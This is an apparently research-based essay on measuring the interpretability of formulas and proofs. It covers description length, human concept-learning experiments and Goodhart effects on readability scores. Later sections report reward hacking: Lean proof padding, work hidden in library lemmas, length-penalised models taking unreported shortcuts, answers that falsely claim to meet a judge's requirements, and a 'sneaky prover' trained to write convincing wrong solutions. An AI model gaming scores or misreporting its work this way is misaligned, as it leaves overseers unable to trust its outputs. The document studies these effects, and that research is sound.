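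Scientists also often know how a formula should behave in extreme cases. For example, the speed of an object falling through air should level off instead of rising forever. *Asymptotics-guided learning and symbolic regression for dispersive resonances* (2026) describes a search that was given the approximate known behaviour of a resonator as an extra input, which it could use or ignore. Over ten runs, the formulas were consistently accurate, with average errors of about one part in ten million for a single resonator. But some may have reproduced part of the known behaviour with other algebra, so a formula can be very accurate without containing the term a physicist would look for.

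The best sign that a formula is interpretable may be that its terms correspond to known mechanisms, as in the Friedmann equation. *Iterated Agent for Symbolic Regression* (2025) reports that a search guided by a language model often produced formulas with structures taken from the scientific field, while PySR and Operon often produced more complex or oscillating ones. This comparison covers eight data sets and relies on the developers' own interpretation of the formulas. A language model trained on a field's textbooks could also add a familiar term that the data don't support.

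Some researchers check whether a formula recurs across repeated searches. *Symbolic Regression for Interpretable Emulation of Proton Collective Flow* (2026), a nuclear physics study, ran PySR 25 times. When several formulas were similarly good, it favoured those that appeared in more runs, since they were less likely to be accidents of the search.

Yu and colleagues propose a test of numerical stability, and they asked people about it. A computer rounds the result of each operation, and some formulas magnify the rounding errors. For example, 10,000x − 9,999x equals x, but computing it this way loses about four significant digits. For 133 known scientific formulas, the loss at the worst step was typically less than one digit. PySR's formulas for the same problems were about as short as the known ones but lost about two digits. AI Feynman's formulas were the longest of any system's but only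 moderately unstable, which Yu and colleagues attribute to the way it builds formulas from meaningful parts.

They then showed 108 volunteers with a background in science or engineering pairs of formulas that were similar in length and accuracy but very different in stability. In 870 judgements, the volunteers chose the more stable formula as more interpretable 69.8% of the time. Length couldn't have predicted these choices, so stability seems to add something. But the more stable formula in each pair lost at least two fewer digits, so the experiment didn't cover smaller differences. Stability also doesn't explain what is wrong with sin(sin(x)), because sin(sin(x)) and x + y + z both lose about an eighth of a digit when all the variables equal 1.

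## In whose language is description length measured?

Description length can predict what people find hard only if we measure it in a language similar enough to their own. A theorem limits how much the choice of language can change description length, but the limit is far too loose to settle which of two proofs or equations is simpler. Psychologists have found that some languages predict people's difficulties better than others, although only for simple rules and patterns.

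### A theorem that seems to settle the matter

The Kolmogorov complexity of a text is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. To count the bits, we have to choose a reference language for the programs. Suppose it is universal, which means that it can express any computation, as ordinary programming languages can. Write A(x) for the complexity of a text x in one universal language and B(x) for its complexity in another. The invariance theorem says that there is a number c such that

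**A(x) and B(x) differ by at most c bits, for every text x**

The proof uses an interpreter, which here is a program written in language A that can run any program written in language B. Suppose the interpreter is 100,000 bits long. Putting it in front of the shortest program in B that prints x makes a program in A that prints x, so A(x) is at most B(x) + 100,000. An interpreter in the other direction limits B(x) in the same way. The constant c is the length of the longer interpreter, and neither interpreter depends on x.

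The choice of language therefore hardly matters when there is enough data. In a collection of 10 billion bits, 100,000 bits is 0.001%. The theorem also helps with prediction. Leike and Hutter (2015) explain in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that a method that predicts a sequence by favouring short programs makes at most a constant number of extra errors if we change the language.

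For a single output, however, the constant can outweigh everything else. Suppose a machine has produced a proof of a million bits that has no shorter description in A. We can define B by two rules:

- The program 0 prints that proof.
- A program that starts with 1 runs the rest of its text as a program in A.

The second rule makes B universal. The chosen proof takes one bit to describe in B, and everything else takes at most one bit more than it did in A. A rival proof half as long as the chosen one would have the shorter description in A, but in B its description would be about half a million bits longer. The theorem still holds, because an interpreter for B written in A has to contain the chosen proof, which makes c about a million.

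Nobody would use B to score proofs, but adding a theorem to a library has a similar effect, because anyone can then use the whole proof by citing the theorem's name.

### Two rules in opposite orders

No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity for every text, so practical scores use weaker languages. Tano, Romano and colleagues (2018), in *Towards a more flexible Language of Thought*, compare two languages for logical rules. Both have "and", "or" and "not". One also has "xor", the exclusive "or", which is true when exactly one of two statements is true. The length of a rule is the number of statements in it plus the number of operators that join them, and "not" is free:

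| Rule | Length without xor | Length with xor |
|---|---|---|
| x xor y | 7 | 3 |
| x or (y and z) | 5 | 5 |
| x xor y xor z | 19 | 5 |

Without xor, we have to write the first rule as "(x and not y) or (y and not x)", which has four statements and three operators. So the first rule is more complex than the second in one language and simpler in the other.

The invariance theorem doesn't apply to these languages, because neither lets us define a new operator. If we could define xor once and reuse it, the definition would add only a fixed length. Instead, adding one more xor to the rule increases the difference in description length between the languages from 4 to 14. Node counts for equations have the same weakness when the notation doesn't allow new definitions.

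The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised a similar problem about evidence in the 1950s. He called an object "grue" if it is green and first examined before a certain date, or blue and not examined before then. "Bleen" is the same with the colours swapped. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so why do we expect emeralds first examined after that date to be green? "Green" may seem simpler to us because the definition of "grue" mentions a date, but someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would find "green" more complicated, because they would have to define it as "grue if first examined before the date, and otherwise bleen".

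In *The Logical Primitives of Thought*, Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman (2016) connect this puzzle with xor, pointing out that "red xor square" is not objectively more complex than "red or square". (Their Goodman is a psychologist, not the philosopher.) They add that Kolmogorov complexity comes close to solving the problem, since the choice of language changes it by at most a constant. That is too generous for short rules or single proofs, where the constant can easily exceed the difference we want to measure.

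### The search for a neutral language

It would help if we could define natural universal languages without mentioning people. Leike and Hutter describe an attempt by Markus Müller, who considered how easily each universal machine can simulate the others. He wanted to give more weight to machines that are easy to simulate and looked for a stable set of weights, but none exists.

Another idea is to accept only languages with short interpreters to and from some standard language. Leike and Hutter point out that this only moves the problem to the choice of standard.

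The choice of language can also matter when the interpreter between two languages is short. Leike and Hutter study AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. They construct a language in which a very short program describes an environment that gives zero reward forever after any departure from a chosen course of action. AIXI then follows that course, even if it means doing nothing, as long as it expects the course to yield a reward above a small threshold. For a threshold of 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, running ordinary programs in the new language takes only about ten extra bits.

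The designer of a readability score has to choose a language for measuring description length, as the designer of AIXI does, and mathematics alone doesn't determine which one. The score can't go wrong in the same way as AIXI, though, because it doesn't act in the world.

### Measuring the language people use

Psychologists can treat the problem as an opportunity. If people find short descriptions easier, then what they find easy is evidence about their language.

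In *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning* (2000), Feldman taught 215 people to recognise invented species of amoeba. The amoebas differed in up to four features, such as the size and number of their nuclei. Participants saw all the members and non-members of a species for 10 to 20 seconds, then sorted the amoebas from memory. Feldman tested 41 types of rule and measured each by the number of features, counting repeats, in its shortest formula using only "and", "or" and "not".

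Six of these types were already famous, because a study from 1961 had found a clear order of difficulty. Type I was the easiest, followed by type II, then types III to V, which were about equal, and finally type VI. Feldman's counts match this order exactly:

| Type | Which amoebas belong | Feldman's count |
|---|---|---|
| I | those without a | 1 |
| II | those with both a and b, or neither | 4 |
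| III | among those with c, the ones without b; among the rest, the ones without a | 6 |
| IV | those with at most one of a, b and c | 6 |
| V | those that have a exactly when they have both b and c | 6 |
| VI | those with an even number of a, b and c | 10 |

The match is partly an accident. Feldman simplified the formulas using rules of thumb, which left two of them longer than necessary. Type III needs only four features ("(c and not b) or (not c and not a)"), and type IV needs only five. Type III therefore ties with type II, although people found it harder.

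Across all 41 types, people made more mistakes as the formulas got longer. They also did better when the species was the smaller of the two groups. Together, these two effects explain about half the variation in performance. Within the six families of rules that Feldman tested, formula length alone explains between 37% and 98% of the variation in average scores.

Feldman concluded that difficulty reflects intrinsic mathematical complexity, not a human bias. But the counts depend on the choice of operators. If we add xor, type VI needs only three features, fewer than type IV, so it should be easier, yet people found it the hardest of the six types. Chater (2000), in *The logic of human learning*, called the result important but asked how far it extends beyond rules like these.

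### Comparing languages against people's answers

Piantadosi and colleagues compared many languages on the same data. They asked 1,596 people online to work out the meaning of an alien word, "wudsy". For each of 25 small sets of coloured shapes, participants guessed which were wudsy and then saw the right answers. There were 108 possible meanings, from "blue" to "the same shape as exactly one other blue object".

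For each language, the researchers built a model learner that favours rules that fit the examples so far and are short in that language. They adjusted each model to people's answers on one series of examples, then used it to predict their answers on another. These are some of the results for rules without words such as "every":

| Language of the model | Variation explained in individual answers | Variation explained in average accuracy per rule |
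|---|---|---|
| "And", "or" and "not" | 87% | 70% |
| The same, with "implies" and "if and only if" | 88% | 60% |
| Only "not both" | 84% | 61% |
| Only "neither … nor" | 85% | 58% |
| Single features, no operators | 54% | 14% |
| Five operators, no preference for short rules | 77% | 6% |

Piantadosi and colleagues judge the languages mainly by how well they predict individual answers. The language with five operators did best, though not clearly better than several others, including the one with only "and", "or" and "not". The two languages with a single operator did significantly worse. One of them uses "not both", the operator in Wolfram's axiom for Boolean algebra, and in it even "a or b" becomes (a·a)·(b·b).

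The last column is more relevant to a readability score, which has to rank things by difficulty. Plain "and", "or" and "not" did best there, and "not both" did about as well as the five operators. Removing the preference for short rules hurt performance much more than changing the language did.

The evidence about quantifiers such as "every" and "there is" was clearer in the full set of meanings. A language with them predicted people's answers much better than one without, although the best language explained only 66% of the variation in individual answers. Quantifying over properties, as in "there is a colour that every object has", made the predictions worse whatever else the language contained. Boolos's short proof, by contrast, relies on reasoning about properties in general. But Piantadosi and colleagues stress that they tested which rules come naturally to people, not which rules people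 can understand.

A short description may also be only part of what makes a rule easy. *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models* (2026) starts from the best of these models and adds a neural network to predict people's answers. It argues that logical rules may not fully explain those answers, since people did far better than chance but were far from perfect.

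### Sequences and shapes

The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and his colleagues have designed similar languages for patterns. In *The language of geometry*, Amalric, Wang and colleagues (2017) showed 23 French adults a dot that jumped between the corners of an octagon and asked them to predict its next position. Their language has instructions for moving one or two corners, reflecting, and repeating other instructions. It can describe a square as "move two corners, four times".

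The length of the shortest description ranged from 5, for going round the octagon in order, to 16, for irregular sequences. People made fewer errors on every regular sequence than on the irregular ones, but error rates didn't always rise with description length. Going two corners forward and one back has length 7 and an error rate of 25.5%, whereas drawing two arcs has length 8 and an error rate of 15%. For young children and for the Munduruku, an Amazonian people with little access to schooling, the researchers needed a reduced version of the language.

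Planton, van Kerkoerle and colleagues (2021), in *A theory of memory for binary sequences*, simplified the language further to describe sequences of two sounds or images. In five experiments, people listened or watched for occasional mistakes in a sequence they had learned, or rated how complex it was. Description length predicted the results better than six rival measures, though not for sequences of only six items. Description length depends little on how long the sequence is. For example, AAABBBAAABBB has the same description length as AAABBB because it repeats the same pattern more times. *Brain-imaging evidence for compression of binary sound sequences in human memory* reports that brain activity increased with description length while people listened to sequences they had learned.

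However, people don't always settle on the shortest description. Revencu and Dehaene, in *Constituency tests in human adults’ language of thought for geometry*, showed 50 adults an animation of a figure being drawn in two parts. Each figure could be divided in two ways, and the animation used one. Participants then had to recognise the figure in two colours. They made 4 percentage points more errors when the colours divided it differently from the animation. They therefore remembered the same figure differently depending on how they had seen it drawn, and a score based only on the figure's shortest description would not reflect this.

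### Twenty minutes of training

A reader's language can also change quickly. Tano and colleagues taught 44 people a series of rules about coloured lights, in sessions that lasted 21 minutes on average. One group practised on rules that are short only with xor. The other practised on rules that "and" and "or" can express briefly. Both groups then learned the same two rules:

| | Practised with xor | Practised with "and" and "or" |
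|---|---|---|
| x and (y xor z) | 111 s | 214 s |
| x and (y or z) | 143 s | 76 s |

The two groups differed on which rule was harder, just as the two languages did. Tano and colleagues suggest that the first group had in effect added xor to its language, and had also come to expect it. Description length measured in one fixed language could not have ranked the two rules correctly for both groups. A specialist and a newcomer to a field presumably differ much more than these groups did.

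### The hidden reader

These results support the argument that description length still relies on a model of the reader. We can make almost any output look simple by choosing a suitable language. If we want the score to track comprehension, we have to choose a language in which the things people find easy have short descriptions, and that requires knowing what people find easy. The model of the reader is therefore in the reference language, where we are less likely to notice it.

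The argument is weakest when it extends these experiments to proofs and programs. Feldman's participants learned categories from examples and Dehaene's followed patterns, but none of them read an argument. The language probably matters at least as much for a long proof, which relies on many definitions, but this needs testing.

The hidden model can also be very small. In Piantadosi and colleagues' table, the model learners that use logical operators have 24 to 27 adjustable numbers, except for the one with no preference for short rules. An AI system would learn much less about people from a list of operators with fixed weights than from training on their approval. So the argument does not remove the safety case for structural proxies that Kumar and Garrabrant's work suggests. It does mean a designer can't call a score independent of readers merely because a program computes it from the text.

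### Can we avoid choosing a reader?

Description length can be measured in standard mathematical notation, which mathematicians have adapted to their needs over centuries. A designer can then count symbols without studying readers again, and this works reasonably well for comparing two proofs that use the same familiar concepts. But counting symbols makes sin(sin(x)) simpler than x + y + z unless someone weights the operators, and machine proofs often depend on concepts that have no standard name.

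Ordinary language has similar limits. When Piantadosi and colleagues asked people to describe the rules they had learned, many wrote just "tallest", which didn't show whether a tie for tallest counted. *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (2023) describes a model that learns rules written as English sentences. Even with rules in everyday language, adjusting the probability it assigned to each rule to fit human judgements made the model generalise more like people.

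One can also fit the language to a library instead of to people, as Aryal did by training a text model on Mathlib. This needs no experiments, and the language can be updated as new definitions enter the library. But the score then reflects the habits of the people who wrote and edited the library, and a student or a mathematician from another field may not be able to follow what they write.

A large language model trained on human text may learn something about its readers. *Minimization of Boolean Complexity in In-Context Concept Learning* (2024) found that language models, like people, learn rules more easily when the rules have short logical descriptions. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) also compares language models with people on this kind of task. This resemblance makes such models attractive for measuring description length, but using them means relying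 on a model of people, which structural proxies were supposed to avoid.

The most promising reply is that the simpler of two outputs in one reasonable language will usually be the simpler in another. *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* says that the constant in the invariance theorem has a reasonable size for reasonable universal machines. If so, switching between such languages can't reverse a large difference in description length. For example, if the interpreters between two languages take 1,000 bits each, switching languages changes the length of a proof's shortest description by at most 1,000 bits. A proof whose shortest description is more than 2,000 bits shorter than another's in the first language must therefore also have the shorter one in the second.

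Piantadosi and colleagues' results partly support this reply, since quite different sets of operators predicted people's answers almost equally well. But a model with no preference for short rules explained 77% of the variation in those answers, which means much of the agreement comes from the examples that all the models saw. The rules were also short, and the languages shared the same basic features, whereas two libraries for a branch of mathematics can differ much more.

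Even when different description languages rank texts by length in the same order, the shorter texts may not be easier to read. Almost any sensible language would give the compact edition of the Riemann proof a shorter description than the edition its makers prepared for readers.

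## What happens when a capable optimiser is rewarded for structure?

A structural score that tracks comprehension in ordinary proofs may stop tracking it once a program searches for proofs that score well. The score keeps rising, but readers gain less from each improvement and can end up worse off. How bad this gets depends on how hard the program searches and on the kinds of error in the score.

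### Four kinds of failure

Goodhart's law, which takes its name from the economist Charles Goodhart, is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, separate four effects that go by this name. Each could spoil a readability score:

- **Regressional.** Choosing the output with the best score also selects for the score's errors. The shortest of many proofs may be short partly because its idea is clear and partly because its notation is cramped.
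- **Extremal.** The score reaches values where the old relationship no longer holds. Among proofs of 50 to 500 lines, the shorter ones may well be easier to read, but we can't infer that a two-line proof is easier still.
- **Causal.** The score and the goal rise together because of something else, so raising the score directly does nothing for the goal. Authors who understand an argument well may both explain it clearly and divide it into lemmas. A program that adds lemmas to a bad explanation still has a bad explanation.
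- **Adversarial.** Someone with other goals exploits the score. Manheim and Garrabrant mention the story that British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras. A prover that earns points for each lemma can breed lemmas.

### How much does selection gain?

The regressional effect is the easiest to calculate. Suppose a score has a correlation of 0.5 with comprehension, and both follow a bell curve. If a program writes 1,000 proofs of the same theorem and keeps the one with the best score, that proof's score will be, on average, about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean. Because the correlation is 0.5, its expected comprehension is half as far above the mean, or about 1.6 standard deviations.

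So the gain in readability is half what the score suggests, but it is still large, and the winner has only about a 3% chance of being harder to understand than the average proof. With a million proofs instead of 1,000, the winner's score rises to 4.9 and its readability to 2.4. Manheim and Garrabrant write that this kind of Goodhart effect "cannot be avoided" with an inexact measure, but here it only makes the optimiser less effective.

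The result depends on the bell curve, where extreme errors are very rare. Suppose instead that one proof in 1,000 contains a trick that raises its score by far more than any difference in quality could. The tricks have nothing to do with comprehension, and they vary so much in size that the biggest one always wins. The winner's average comprehension, in standard deviations above the mean, is then:

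| Proofs to choose from | Chance that at least one has a trick | Comprehension if there were no tricks | Comprehension with tricks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 10% | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 1.9 | 0.0 |

Searching harder for high-scoring outputs improves their quality at first, then reverses the improvement. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version of this in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They model a score as true quality plus an error and consider the average quality of outputs that score above a threshold. Suppose the error is heavy-tailed, meaning roughly that huge errors are much more common than under a bell curve, and quality is not. As the threshold rises, the average quality of these outputs then falls back to that of all outputs, because almost every very high score comes from one huge error. If the error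 has light enough tails and quality has no upper limit, average quality instead rises without limit.

Both results assume that errors are independent of quality, which Kwa and colleagues say seems false in practice. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) develops a version without this assumption. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, where further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, where it does harm, and proves that which form applies depends on the tail of the error distribution.

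Nobody seems to have measured these tails for structural scores. Kwa and colleagues sampled scores from two AI models that imitate human ratings and found them mostly consistent with light tails. They also note that a score with an upper limit prevents the catastrophic case. A score that rewards brevity has such a limit, because no proof is shorter than one token. But the limit does little for readability if the shortest proofs are single calls to automation.

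### How to satisfy each score without helping a reader

A line count is the easiest to fool. The procedural proof that a divides b + c had four lines of commands, and semicolons turn them into one:

```lean
theorem dvd_sum (a b c : Nat) (h₁ : a ∣ b) (h₂ : a ∣ c) : a ∣ b + c := by
  obtain ⟨k, rfl⟩ := h₁; obtain ⟨m, rfl⟩ := h₂; rw [← Nat.mul_add]; apply Nat.dvd_mul_right
```

This has three more symbols than before and is slightly harder to read. Counting tokens prevents this trick but rewards another, which is replacing an argument with a tactic such as `omega` or `simp`.

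We could reward intermediate claims to make up for that. A prover can then write this:

```lean
theorem keep (a b : Nat) (h : a ≤ b) : a ≤ b := by
  have h₁ : b ≥ a := h
  have h₂ : a ≤ b := h₁
  have h₃ : b ≥ a := h₂
  exact h₃
```

The proof contains three claims, uses all of them, and links them in a chain, but they all mean the same thing. A rule against restating a known fact would catch this example. It might not catch a variant such as a + 0 ≤ b, and the prover gets many more attempts than the person writing the rules. Counting how often later proofs use each lemma is no safer, because one of the most cited items in Mathlib is the rule that everything equals itself.

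Useless lemmas also appear when nobody rewards them directly. LEGO-Prover's library, for example, was almost unused, although it would have seemed rich judging by its number of lemmas. When Berlot-Attwell and colleagues stopped LEGO-Prover from sharing anything between problems, it solved only one problem fewer in a small test.

The last trick is to move the proof somewhere else:

```lean
theorem four_times (n : Nat) : (n + n) + (n + n) = 2 * (2 * n) :=
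  aux_317 n
```

If `aux_317` is a library theorem with the same statement, a proof that just cites it can be two tokens long and teach the reader nothing. Description length handles this well if it includes the library. But nobody would count all of Mathlib toward the length of each proof, so some library has to be left out of the count, and a prover that can add to that library can hide its work there.

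Formulas have a similar loophole. A node count treats a constant with 500 digits as one node, so a search could store much of its data in the digits. Bartlett and colleagues' version of description length closes this loophole because more precise constants make the description longer.

### What length penalties do to reasoning

Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) is a well-known study of how a proxy diverges from a better measure as optimisation continues. The most relevant measurements, however, come from language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers often train these models to reason briefly because long reasoning is expensive.

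Reasoning can become hard to read even without a length penalty. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a model on school mathematics and rewarded only correct answers. Its solutions grew longer as it solved each problem in several ways, and later became largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) reports that the same kind of reward made written reasoning less useful to a checking program on 17 tasks, sometimes because it had become too vague to check. A length penalty might even remove some of the padding in such reasoning.

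Such penalties do compress reasoning. In *Shorten After You're Right*, Yuan, Xie and colleagues (2026) cut its length by 40% on logic problems while accuracy rose by 14 points, and by 33% on mathematics with no loss of accuracy. But the design of the penalty matters. In *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), a fixed penalty for every step badly hurt performance on hard competition problems, probably because those problems need more steps. These results cover length and accuracy, so they don't show how readability changed.

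*Side effects of length penalty in RL* looks at what else a length penalty changes. The researchers gave a small model points for correct answers to mathematics problems and deducted up to 40% for length. They then gave it multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a professor's opinion. When the hint changed the model's answer, they checked whether its reasoning gave the hint as a reason. The penalty made this more common. An earlier study had found the opposite, but it searched for keywords, so it also counted reasoning as honest when the model mentioned the professor but claimed to ignore the advice.

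The same model also took more shortcuts. Asked to count the spelling mistakes in a long text that contained one, the original model checked every word and was right 94% of the time. After training with the penalty, it was right 84% of the time. In half of its failures, it had checked whole paragraphs at once and found nothing. A short report that a text has no mistakes is easy to read even when it is wrong. With 100 attempts per model, the difference in accuracy could be partly luck, but we would expect a reward for brevity to encourage such shortcuts.

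Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, tested whether reasoning helps a weaker reader. They collected 84,396 pieces of reasoning from 12 models, cut each off at various points, and had two much smaller models continue from there. The more often the small models reached the right answer, the better the reasoning scored. These are four of the 12 models:

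| Model | Accuracy | Rank for brevity | Rank for helping weaker models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 4 | 11 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 10 | 1 |
| Magistral-Small | 62% | 2 | 12 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 12 | 2 |

Across all the models, longer reasoning correlated with more help (0.68). Length alone could explain part of this, since the first half of a long text contains more than the first half of a short one. But the ranking stayed similar when Roytburg and colleagues adjusted for length, and when they removed passages that gave away the answer. They attribute the pattern to concise models skipping steps that a weaker reader can't supply. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* similarly reports that an AI monitor tends to judge a model's behaviour more accurately when the model's reasoning is longer.

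These comparisons are weak evidence about how a length penalty affects human comprehension, because the models compared differ in many ways and the readers were other models.

Leaving out a length penalty can also distort a model's output. In *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025), a model trained without one wrote ever longer answers while its reasoning stayed about the same length, apparently because the scoring favoured long answers. Adding the penalty corrected this. Whether shorter output is better therefore depends on whether the rest of the reward favours long or short answers.

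Bourigault found that about a third of one program's savings on formal proofs came from edits that hid explicit reasoning. This is the closest thing to a measurement for such proofs.

### Scores that rose on their own

Other kinds of automatic score show the same pattern. *READ More than What You See* (2026) trained a model to describe films for blind audiences, rewarding it for using the same words as a reference description. Longer training kept raising the word-overlap scores, but the descriptions became less accurate about the action and harder to tell apart, probably because common words and generic phrases are likely to match a reference. A prover rewarded for text that a language model can easily predict could also drift towards stock phrases.

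An AI judge can be easy to fool too. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a judge scored answers against a list of requirements. During training, the answers increasingly included claims that they met the requirements, even when the required derivation or explanation was missing. The judge could still give such answers high marks.

Flesch Reading Ease, the best-known readability formula for English, depends only on the average number of words per sentence and syllables per word. "We are done" scores 119, well above the level for very easy text, while "The function is continuous because it is differentiable" scores below 20. A program that deletes every reason from a proof would therefore score very well. *RLDE* (2026), which trains an editing program partly on this formula, warns that the program might delete text to raise the score.

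### Combining scores or optimising less

*RLDE* combines three scores, weighting Flesch Reading Ease at 40%, the predictability of the text at 35%, and grammar at 25%. Combining scores can help a lot if their errors are independent. If four such scores each have a correlation of 0.5 with comprehension, their average has a correlation of 0.76. The highest-scoring of 1,000 proofs would then be about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean for comprehension, compared with 1.6 using a single score.

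Structural scores tend to be wrong in the same cases. One call to `omega` can reduce the number of lines, tokens, tactics and named lemmas at once, so averaging the four counts would hardly help. It makes more sense to pair brevity with a score that falls when something is missing. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) separates legibility (whether a person can follow the reasoning) from coverage (whether the reasoning includes everything needed to reach the answer). A response that says only "The answer is 5" is easy to read but leaves out all the reasoning needed to reach that answer.

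To judge coverage, though, we have to know which steps a reader can fill in, so we again need a model of the reader. Bourigault's rule that automation may not replace explicit reasoning is a cruder substitute, but once written it can be applied without such a model.

Another remedy is to stop early. In the bell-curve example, choosing the best of 10 proofs gives about half the gain in comprehension of choosing the best of 1,000, and leaves fewer chances to find a trick. More generally, *Embedded Agency* (2019) argues that typical outputs avoid extremal Goodhart effects, which come from optimising too hard. But it is hard to know when to stop. In the example with tricks, 100 proofs is the best of the four choices, but we could find that out only by measuring comprehension. Kirchner and colleagues say they know of no principled way to stop training early for the sake of legibility.

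Developers usually limit optimisation differently, by penalising a model for moving too far from its original behaviour. Kwa and colleagues prove that this can fail when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed. Suppose a model behaves exactly as before, except that one output in 1,000 uses a trick worth a million points. Its average score rises by about 1,000 points, although it has barely changed and its other outputs are no better. The penalty works when the errors are light-tailed and independent. It also indirectly takes human readers into account, because the original model learned from human writing, and a model that stays close to it stays close to how people explain things.

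### Testing on readers without training on them

Designers can test a program's output on readers without making the results part of its reward. The program might optimise length and reuse, and every few months a group of readers would answer questions about its proofs or look for planted mistakes. If the score had risen but the readers were doing no better, the designers would know that the score no longer tracked readability. This keeps most of the independence that Kumar and Garrabrant want, because the program never receives the readers' answers.

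A test with human readers loses some of its value as an independent check if the designers use the results to choose between scoring rules. The chosen rule may also have scored best partly by luck, so testing it on a second group of readers would give a fairer estimate of how well it works. Finding enough readers for repeated tests is a bigger obstacle, especially for long research proofs.

### A weaker model as the reader

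Kirchner and colleagues use a small language model in place of the reader. Their method, a prover-verifier game, has three roles:

1. A small verifier learns to predict whether a solution to a mathematics problem is correct.
2. A helpful prover, which is a much larger model, earns points for solutions that are correct and that convince the verifier.
3. A sneaky prover, which is the same large model with different instructions, earns points for wrong solutions that convince the verifier.

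After each round, the verifier retrains on a mixture that includes both provers' latest solutions. It gradually gets harder to fool, so the helpful prover has to write solutions that even a weak model can recognise as correct.

People benefited too, judging the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately in later rounds under the same 45-second limit. By the end, the solutions were as easy to check as before training, and more of them were correct. This is the best evidence that any automatic reward can keep output legible to people under heavy optimisation, but it covers only school mathematics, and judging correctness quickly is only one part of comprehension.

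The sneaky prover seems to be essential. In a pilot study, which Kirchner and colleagues say had design flaws, a single prover earned points only for convincing the verifier. The verifier still became harder to fool, but people were no better at judging the solutions. The verifier's size also matters. The method worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's training compute. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable, and a verifier as large as the prover did not get harder to fool.

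The helpful prover solved about 60% of the problems, compared with about 80% for a model trained only to be correct. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, avoid most of this loss by dividing the work between two models. One solves the problem, and the other rewrites the solution so that a weak verifier can check it. With smaller models than Kirchner and colleagues used, the solver got 57.0% of problems right, and 56.9% were still right after rewriting. A single prover trained in the ordinary game got 22.3% right. The rewritten solutions became shorter and more structured over the rounds, but Kim and Lee did not test them on people.

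This division suits formal proofs, where a proof assistant has already confirmed the result and the remaining task is to write a version that people can follow. However, the verifier would have to work without the proof assistant, because a program that can check any proof doesn't distinguish clear proofs from unclear ones.

In *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*, Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026) reward a model when other models can continue its reasoning. They cut the reasoning off after 25%, 50% and 75%, pass each part to three other models, and give a point each time one of them reaches the original answer. On its own, this reward lowered accuracy by two to three percentage points, so they trained for correct answers separately. The reasoning became shorter and more direct, even though the reward doesn't mention length, and an AI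 judge rated it more legible. But a model could earn the full reward by announcing its answer in the first line. To detect this, Roytburg and colleagues use a second measure of whether the help arrives gradually or all at once.

All these methods put a model of the reader into the reward. That model is limited, since Kirchner and colleagues' verifier learns which solutions are correct, not which ones people like. But the training also produces a model that specialises in wrong solutions that look right. In the pilot study, people found this model's mistakes harder to spot with each round. Kumar and Garrabrant hoped to keep such knowledge of how to mislead people out of these systems.
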